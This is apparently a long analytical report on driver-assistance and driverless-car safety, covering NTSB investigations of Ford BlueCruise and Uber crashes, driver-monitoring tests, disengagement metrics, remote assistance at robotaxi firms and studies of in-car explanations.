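The system had alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead and in view. He evidently looked up long enough to clear the alert, then went back to the touchscreen. So the alert worked as its designers intended, but he still didn't notice the stopped car. NTSB cites a laboratory study that helps explain this. When only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, people who glimpsed each scene missed 57% of the hazards, even obvious ones.

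### A phone in line with the road

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The crash killed both of the other drivers, one of whom was standing on the road while the other was getting out of his car.

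The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the Ford driver's gaze was on the windshield for all of the last 5 seconds before impact. But a picture taken by the same camera 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone.

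To find out how the software would classify such a gaze, investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility. A man about three inches taller than her looked at a series of targets while the investigators read off the zone the software assigned.

| Where he looked | Zone with no phone in the way | Zone while he held a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Two marks on the windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
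| Two marks just below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments, though one reading alternated with windshield |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested |
| The phone | | Windshield |

The software tracked his eyes well, but it mistook looking at the phone for looking at the road. It measures the direction of a gaze and not the distance to its target, and the phone was in the same direction as the road. The camera, mounted low and facing the driver, could not see the phone. The test involved one man in a parked car, so it cannot show how often this error occurs on the road, but it does show that the Philadelphia driver could have been reading her phone without triggering an alert.

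### Alcohol, speed and Ford's reply

Ford's spokesperson said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol impairment was a key factor in the crashes (Noble, *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*). The point about alcohol is right for Philadelphia, where NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports that she faces a charge of DUI homicide. In San Antonio, however, the drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda. His drunkenness may explain why his car was there, but not why the Ford's driver, who showed no signs of intoxication, failed to see it.

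The statement about equipment failures is accurate but not very reassuring, because the equipment was working as designed. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual doesn't say so. Ford told investigators that it would not expect automatic emergency braking of that generation to react to a stationary car when the Mach-E is traveling at high speed in the dark. This left the driver as almost the only protection against hitting a stopped car, with only the monitoring system to check on the driver.

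Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. Given the curve of the road, the Elantra was visible from at least 524 feet, a distance a car covers in about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 8 seconds at 45 mph. The actual view may have been shorter, because another car had just swerved out of the way. Ford sells a cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. Ford maintains that neither this feature nor emergency braking was found to be a factor in either crash. That is hard to reconcile with NTSB's findings, which list the failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause in San Antonio and the poor integration of speed control as one in Philadelphia.

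In letters sent in April, NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make the monitoring systems in its new vehicles warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, detect when a driver is looking at an object held in front of the road rather than at the road itself, and give alerts sooner. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car capable of Level 2 driving. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter speed tolerances. Ford promised "serious consideration." According to Noble, Ford already requires emergency braking to be on in BlueCruise version 1.4 and later. NHTSA, which can force a recall, was still conducting its own investigation when the recommendations came out.

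NTSB also repeated an older recommendation that all new vehicles detect when a driver is impaired by alcohol and prevent or limit their driving. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on this by November 2024, but the department missed the deadline. Such a system would probably have helped more in Philadelphia than better phone detection, since it could have stopped the trip.

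### What a good test measures

An evaluator needs at least four results: how much distraction the system misses, how often it gives a false alarm, how long it takes to alert, and what the car does if the driver ignores the alert.

The first two have to be judged together, because a system that sounded all the time would miss nothing. Suppose an evaluator divides a long record of driving into 10,000 ten-second periods, and the driver is dangerously distracted in 500 of them. These are invented results for two systems:

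| | Sensitive system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted periods detected | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| False alarms in the other 9,500 periods | 475 (5%) | 95 (1%) |
| Share of alerts that are false | 51% | 21% |

If false alarms lead drivers to ignore half of the sensitive system's alerts, it corrects only 225 distracted periods. The cautious system corrects 315 if drivers respond to nine in ten of its alerts. A test that counts only missed distraction would still favor the sensitive system. Evaluators can find out how drivers respond only by testing the system on people who have used it for a while.

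The evaluator should measure the time to alert from the moment the driver's eyes leave the road. At 75 mph, a car covers 550 feet in the 5 seconds before Ford's first alert, and 880 feet before the chime if the driver is looking at the instrument panel. The evaluator should repeat the measurement at night and with drivers of different heights, with and without glasses, because a camera that works well on one face may fail on another.

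The car's response to an ignored alert can be dangerous. A car that stops in a highway lane because its driver is asleep poses the same hazard as the stopped Honda in San Antonio. A test should therefore record whether the car stops, where it stops, and whether it warns the traffic behind.

### European and American tests

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, sets much stricter thresholds than Ford used. A car must meet them to get a top rating. NTSB compares the two:

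| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Single look away from the road | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

In San Antonio, the 3-second limit would have brought the last alert forward by at least 2 seconds, to 10 seconds or more before the crash, but these rules might not have changed the outcome. The driver's later glances at the road, none longer than 0.4 seconds, would not have reset the count. But if he looked at the road for 2 seconds just after the alert, the count would have restarted, and his remaining glances at the touchscreen would not have totaled 10 seconds before impact. The surviving data have a gap just after the alert,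 so it is unknown whether he did. In Philadelphia, phone detection would have addressed the problem directly, provided that the drunk driver responded to the alert.

IIHS rates the whole set of safeguards in a partially automated car. According to its *Partial automation safeguards*, a good rating requires a system to monitor both gaze and hand position and to give visual and audible warnings. Testers check, for example, whether the system notices a driver holding a phone-shaped object. IIHS also assesses reminders and emergency procedures.

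The first IIHS ratings, in March 2024, covered 14 systems. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that only Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, while two were marginal and the other 11 got the lowest rating. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the institute's president, David Harkey, pointed out that at least one system did well in each category, so the fixes already exist. The ratings are now more than two and a half years old, and several manufacturers were already updating their software when the ratings came out, so they are better evidence about what the industry was willing to sell in 2024 than about cars on sale today.

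NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, but most of those competitors did badly, so the comparison is only weak evidence that BlueCruise is good. The two organisations also disagreed about some cars, which suggests that a rating depends a good deal on how the testers weight the categories.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze during manual and partially automated driving. The US has no equivalent standard. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for in-car screens recommend that no glance last more than 2 seconds. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, however, every glance at the touchscreen was shorter than that.

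### Drivers after weeks of alerts

Laboratory tests usually show how people respond to their first few alerts. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The car monitored them only through torque on the steering wheel.

Wilson's *Source*, a forum repost of the institute's press release, reports that participants drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every 3 miles. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so those warnings were false alarms if judged by whether the driver was holding the wheel.

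*Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* adds that only 72 warnings escalated because the driver responded too slowly, and that 16 of those ended with the system locking the driver out. Camera footage from the car showed that many drivers had learned how long they had between reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that some used this knowledge to continue doing something distracting, pausing only to respond quickly to each alert, which is easier than supervising the car. An engineer who looked only at the car's logs would miss this and might conclude that the warnings worked 98% of the time.

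The study is small and has no comparison group without alerts, so it cannot show whether the drivers would have been even more distracted without them. The drivers also used a system that did not monitor their eyes. Camera-based monitoring should make this adaptation harder, but the San Antonio driver's glances met a camera-based system's requirements in much the same way, whether or not he intended them to.

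*A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* also found that results from a driver's first session can mislead. In that session, new users paid more attention to the road with partial automation than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention under automation had fallen on the simpler highway, and they were getting more warnings. An evaluator who tested them only in the first session would have concluded that the system made them more attentive.

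### Does more attention mean fewer crashes?

Good evidence shows that long glances away from the road are dangerous. NTSB describes a simulator study of manual driving in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just as drivers looked up from a screen in the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. Studies of everyday driving also link distracting activities to a higher crash risk.

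A monitoring system that halves distraction will not necessarily halve crashes, because attentive drivers also miss failures. In the Volvo experiment, nearly all of the 76 drivers were looking at the road when the obstacle appeared, so a camera would have rated most of them as attentive, but 28% hit the obstacle.

Suppose drivers look away 20% of the time, and miss 80% of sudden failures while looking away and 28% while watching. The overall share they miss is then

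m = 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 38%

If better monitoring cuts the time drivers spend looking away to 10%, *m* falls to 33%. This halves distraction but reduces missed failures by only about 14%. The benefit would be larger if the alerts mainly prevented the longest and most dangerous glances. It would be smaller if drivers looked up just to silence the alert, and it could disappear if they began to rely on the alerts to tell them when to pay attention.

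None of these studies measures whether cars with better monitoring crash less. The most direct test would be the randomised trial of updates suggested earlier for Tesla, with the two groups differing only in their alert rules. The trial would also need to count crashes that happen with the driver-assistance system off, because stricter alerts may lead some people to stop using it.

Most manufacturers could not run this trial today because they don't reliably learn of crashes involving their cars. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the national total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of most crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB called. NTSB therefore wants NHTSA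 to require automatic crash notification in every new car with Level 2 capability.

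## Safety drivers and remote assistants

A carmaker has little control over who supervises its partial automation, but a company testing its own driverless cars can choose its supervisors, train them for weeks, limit their hours and film them at work. Uber did all of this before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

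### Training and shifts

Uber trained its safety drivers for at least three weeks. They learned the company's rules in a classroom, practised on a closed course where motorised dummies represented pedestrians, and then drove public roads with a mentor. On the job, they had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. Steering, braking or accelerating switched the automation off at once. Uber banned phones, capped driving at 10 hours a day and required a break after at most four and a half hours.

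The driver in Tempe had completed this training and driven the same 11-mile test loop 73 times with the automation on. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### What the software decided in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 mph. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her, but it never correctly classified her or predicted her path.

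| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
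| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane, and its designers had not included pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect such pedestrians, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Well before the last second, the car made the unsafe decision to hold its speed while repeatedly failing to identify something in the road ahead.

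The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms were common and a safety driver was supposed to take over. It did not alert her during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

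Besides the one-second wait, Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up, allowing it to increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. The car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19 m/s when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that even if the car had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times as high, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

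The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Uber and Volvo worried that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system working. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

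### What the safety driver and the company did

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. The final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

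An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the woman 243 feet ahead. The NTSB calculates that braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have prevented the crash. That limit seems cautious, since a car can stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet at the braking rate police measured there. This leaves 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to react.

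The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Its managers rarely watched the videos from the inward-facing cameras, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched the videos of this driver. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

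Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its rule on phone use. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Because managers usually checked the videos only after someone reported a problem, the figure doesn't show how common phone use was, but the driver in Tempe was clearly not the only one. Uber had designed its software to leave emergencies to safety drivers, but it rarely checked whether they were paying attention. A company could estimate how often its safety drivers stop watching the road by reviewing a random sample of video each week.

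Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a limit of four hours a shift in the driver's seat. A camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

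### Why a low disengagement rate can mislead

A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or a safety concern, or when the system switches itself off. California requires companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year. These companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the 12 months to November 2025, according to California DMV (2026), about twice the 4.5 million reported a year earlier in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

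People often treat miles per disengagement as a score for the software, but it also depends on the roads and the safety drivers. These three invented fleets would report the same rate:

| Fleet | Failures per million miles | Driver takes over | Driver misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, busy streets, alert drivers | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Weak software, easy roads, alert drivers | 100 | 99 | 1 |
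| Mediocre software, busy streets, passive drivers | 198 | 99 | 99 |

The second fleet might fail 2,000 times per million miles on the first fleet's streets. The third fleet is 99 times as dangerous as the first. If its drivers were more alert, its disengagement rate would rise.

Companies can also reduce the number of disengagements by telling drivers to wait. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had merely misclassified something. This rule avoids needless takeovers but leaves less time for necessary ones. A simple count of disengagements also ignores their timing. In Tempe, the driver switched the automation off by putting a hand on the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which would count the same as a takeover that prevented a crash.

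The delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cites this decline in calling the technology unproven. The software may have got worse, but Nuro could also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. An evaluator trying to explain the decline would need the reason for each takeover, the type of road, and simulations of what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over, like those Waymo ran for its 2019 test miles.

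### One request for remote help

Once a company removes the safety driver, any human help is remote. Seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the assistants at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to dispatchers who advise human truckers. In its letter, Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its assistants do not watch any particular car.

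A Waymo car may request help when it encounters an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed. Software sends the request to an available assistant trained to handle that type. Data typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between the car and a US centre, or 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. The assistant studies the scene and replies, and the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile, the car continues to make its own driving decisions and usually resolves the question before the assistant answers. The car can use or reject any advice it receives. The assistant then takes the next request, which can come from any car in the fleet.

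A remote assistant may answer a simple question, such as whether the cabin is clean, or draw a path around an obstacle. Waymo describes a case in which a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Motional's cars usually stop first and send a proposed plan, which the assistant approves or replaces, for example with two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

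All seven companies say their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. This claim is believable when the advice is a path, because the car can check the path for obstacles. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to reject, because the car requests help when its software has low confidence in its own answer.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo stopped, as the law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No one was hurt.

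The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant was wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US driver's licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, while the Waymo staff the report identifies as lacking US licences are overseas. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds matters little when a bus has stopped with its signals on.

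The report is right, however, that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. The car was behaving safely when it requested assistance, and the human's answer made it less safe. This is the same kind of harm as *h*, the crashes that supervisors cause by intervening wrongly, although no crash followed here. Waymo describes remote assistance as advice rather than control, which is accurate for steering and braking, but here the advice determined whether the car went.

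A safer design would require more evidence to release the car than to keep it waiting, because a car that waits for a bus whose signals are off delays traffic for a few seconds, while a car that passes a bus with its signals on may hit a child. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 case in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because the same poor image could mislead them both.

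### What companies told the Senate

Markey's letters contained 14 questions. The table combines the written replies with later answers to the senator's staff.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Typical one-way delay | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms (worst case 500) | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | No |
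| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driver's licence, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. Its US-based team handles collisions and other complex events. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the overseas staffing risky because it adds a tenth of a second of delay and the assistants lack US licences. The added delay is a weak objection when the assistant needs several seconds to answer. A pedestrian can walk about 7 metres in 5 seconds, but only 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The lack of US licences is a more reasonable concern. The best test would be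 to compare the assistants' error rates at each centre, but Waymo has not published them.

Shift lengths also vary. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with three or four days off a week. May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the letters gives error rates that would show whether longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

No company disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Motional came closest, saying that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this describes the mix of requests, not their number. Most companies also did not describe incidents to which remote help had contributed. Motional said it had no such incidents. Waymo, writing five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin, called this information confidential. Incidents are more important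 than the number of requests for judging safety, because one wrong answer about a school bus is worse than many harmless questions about a dirty cabin.

### What 70 people can do for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is too few people to be secretly driving the fleet. The cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, which at an average of 20 mph means that about 1,200 were moving at any moment. Seventy people could drive at most 6% of them.

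The figures are consistent with either frequent or rare requests, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 10.6 seconds of staff time for each mile the fleet drives. If they spend half of that time on requests and each request takes 30 seconds, a car gets an answer about every 6 miles, or nearly twice per trip. If they spend a tenth of it on requests and each takes a minute, a car gets an answer about every 57 miles.

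### Tesla's onboard and remote staff

Tesla says its Austin robotaxi service has been fully autonomous from the start, although the first cars carried an employee who could intervene. Someone in the car can see a hazard as it develops and respond within a second or two. Tesla's remote staff usually join only after the car or a passenger sends a request for help, so they are much less likely to prevent a sudden crash.

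According to Tesla's letter, remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto can talk to passengers, unlock doors, change the route, restart systems and move the car a short distance forwards or backwards. They can also drive the car, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving is a rare last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

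The speed limit makes this much less risky than ordinary remote driving. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph, compared with 4 metres at 30 mph. But 1.3 metres is enough to reach a pedestrian standing by the bumper, and Tesla did not disclose its delay. Remote driving also requires constant attention, whereas an assistant can answer a question and move on to the next request.

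An evaluator who separates Tesla's supervised miles from its driverless ones should therefore also record when remote staff drove.

### What an evaluator should measure

The number of times that bad advice leads to a bad action is

wrong actions per million miles = q × e × a

where *q* is the number of answers that remote staff give per million miles, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *a* is the share of wrong answers that the car acts on. Suppose a fleet gets an answer every 50 miles, or 20,000 per million miles. If 0.5% are wrong and the car acts on a tenth of those, there are 10 wrong actions per million miles. Better software might halve the number of questions, but if the remaining questions are harder and people get twice as many wrong, safety does not improve.

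| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Requests per mile | Count all requests and all answers, by type of question and city |
| Answer accuracy | Have reviewers answer a random sample again without seeing the first answer |
| Delay | Time each request from question to usable answer, and report the slowest 1% as well as the average |
| Workload per person | Record how busy each assistant is and how long the queue gets in the worst hour |
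| Refusal of bad advice | Send deliberately wrong answers in simulation and on a test track |
| Lost connection | Cut the link during a turn, at a junction and on a fast road, and record where the car stops |

Measuring the accuracy of assistants' answers takes a large sample. 3,000 correct answers in a row would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for a fleet with no deaths. The evaluator should sample dangerous questions separately, because assistants could be nearly perfect on cleanliness checks and poor on questions about school buses.

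A team that can handle the average workload may still be too small when many cars need help at once. Suppose 500 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. That keeps about eight people busy, so a team of 20 is more than enough. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and each car asks ten questions an hour, the work requires 83 people. The team of 20 can answer only 1,200 of the 5,000 questions each hour, and cars may be left waiting at junctions.

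Hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections during a San Francisco blackout, and some blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. The companies say a car that loses its connection will find a safe place to stop, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can be dangerous even if each stop would be safe on its own. Evaluators should therefore test a loss of connection across a whole simulated fleet as well as in a single car.

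### A sound fallback or a hidden dependence

Waymo's safety chief told the Senate in February 2026 that some of the company's remote staff were in the Philippines. Changing Lanes objected to treating this as a shameful admission and called for more open discussion of how humans and automated vehicles work together. Markey argues that frequent requests for remote help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that nobody can assess those claims while the companies withhold the numbers.

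Waymo's crash record already reflects remote help, so that help does not invalidate the record. Remote staff are also too slow to deserve much credit for avoiding emergencies, because a car has to respond to a child running into the road before a remote assistant could read a question about it. They can still help afterwards. When a Waymo hit a girl in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

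Markey's concern matters more when a fleet grows or its connection fails. A fleet that needs help every 6 miles depends on its staff and network far more than one that needs it every 600 miles, even if their crash rates are the same today. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, which would be good evidence that it depends less on remote help, but it has not published the figures.

Waymo argues that disclosure could reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. This may justify withholding detailed logs from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. A national requirement to report requests, wrong answers and lost connections would also apply to every company, so none would lose an advantage by disclosing first.

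## Explaining the car's decisions to the person inside

Every driver who hit the obstacle in the Volvo experiment had trusted the car to handle it. A message about what the car had detected, or what it was about to do, might have corrected that belief in time. Researchers have tried spoken messages, symbols and graphics on the windshield, and some newer driving models write a reason for each manoeuvre. Most experiments have measured whether people like and trust such explanations, which is a poor guide to whether the explanations prevent crashes.

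### What an explanation can change

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask drivers why the car acted, or what it will do next | Whether they would act on this in time |
| Trust | Ratings on a questionnaire | Whether the system deserves the trust |
| Reliance | Record when drivers use the system and look away | Whether they chose safe moments |
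| Takeover performance | Time the response to a failure and measure steering and braking | How drivers respond when failures are years apart |
| Crashes | Count them in a large fleet | Which part of the explanation helped |

Higher trust can make a driver less safe, as it probably did in the Volvo. Calibrated trust helps because it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. An average trust score does not measure calibration, because it would also rise if people trusted the system more in conditions where it is unreliable, such as fog.

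Passengers in a driverless car have no controls, so explanations may affect their comfort and willingness to ride, but hardly the risk of a crash.

Messages also differ in content and timing. While a car waits to turn left across traffic, its screen could show what it is doing ("Waiting"), why ("Oncoming car") or how certain it is ("Speed of oncoming car unclear"). In the failed turn described at the start of this report, only a message about certainty would have helped, and only if the software had detected that its speed estimate was poor. A message before the turn leaves the driver time to brake. A message during the turn draws attention away from the road, and one afterwards can only help the driver next time.

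### Spoken reasons and their timing

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as jaywalkers. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

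The only significant difference in driving was how often drivers ran over the edge of the road, which happened 2.81 times per driver with "Car is braking" alone and 1.06 times with the combined message. The groups did not differ significantly in collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs or driving time. The combined message made drivers more anxious, and they preferred hearing only the reason.

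This is weak evidence that announcing an action without a reason is dangerous. Koo and colleagues tested six measures of driving, and the only significant result has a p-value of about 0.01, which rises to about 0.06 after a standard correction for six tests. It is also odd that a message about braking should mainly affect steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action makes drivers passive. The drivers with the fewest excursions liked their message least, which is a reason not to choose messages by popularity.

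Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, varied when a car explained its actions. Their 32 participants each took four rides in a simulated Level 4 car that did unexpected but reasonable things, such as stopping for an emergency vehicle. On one ride the car explained each action 7 seconds beforehand, and on another within a second afterwards. On a third it asked for permission, and on the fourth it gave no explanation. Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Explaining them afterwards did not increase trust, and neither workload nor anxiety differed significantly between the rides.

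Each kind of ride had its own three events, so the events may account for part of the difference in trust. The participants were also told not to take over, and none did, so the study cannot show whether an early explanation helps a driver intervene.

Seven seconds' notice is realistic for a change of route but not for most emergencies. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, barely enough time to say "pedestrian". Early messages are most useful when the car can predict a takeover, for example when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. In *When there is no rush to take over*, a simulator experiment with 32 people, some drivers received information first, then a warning, and finally a command to take over. They looked at the road sooner, took over sooner and reported less workload than drivers who received a single message. The earlier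 notice may have helped them as much as the content of the messages did.

Frequent messages can become a nuisance. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) gave 41 people virtual-reality rides in a fully automated car. One version of the car spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the selective version much less disruptive and trusted it no less. The finding is useful for robotaxi designers, but a supervising driver may need to hear things that a passenger can safely miss.

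### Showing uncertainty and what the car detects

The case for displaying uncertainty rests largely on simulator studies. Du and colleagues cite two from 2013. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show how well the system could cope. Drivers who had the bars took over faster when necessary but also spent longer on other tasks. Beller and colleagues found that drivers who saw a simple uncertainty symbol had more time to collision when the automation failed. *Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, found that drivers adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty and that the display improved their trust calibration.

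Such a display helps only if the system's uncertainty rises before it fails. Suppose that drivers miss 15% of failures without a display. With the display, they miss 5% of the failures it signals but 40% of the others, because they depend on it. If the display signals 80% of failures, drivers miss 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, a small improvement. If it signals only 60%, they miss 19% and would be safer without it. None of these experiments shows how often a real system's uncertainty rises before a failure. Drivers also have to look down to read a display in the instrument cluster.

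A display of what the car detects could help the driver even when the software is confidently wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Some drivers saw coloured boxes on the windshield around each object the car had detected, some saw a green line showing its planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, and the rest saw both or neither. When the car failed, it gave no warning, but the hazard had no box around it or had the green line running through it.

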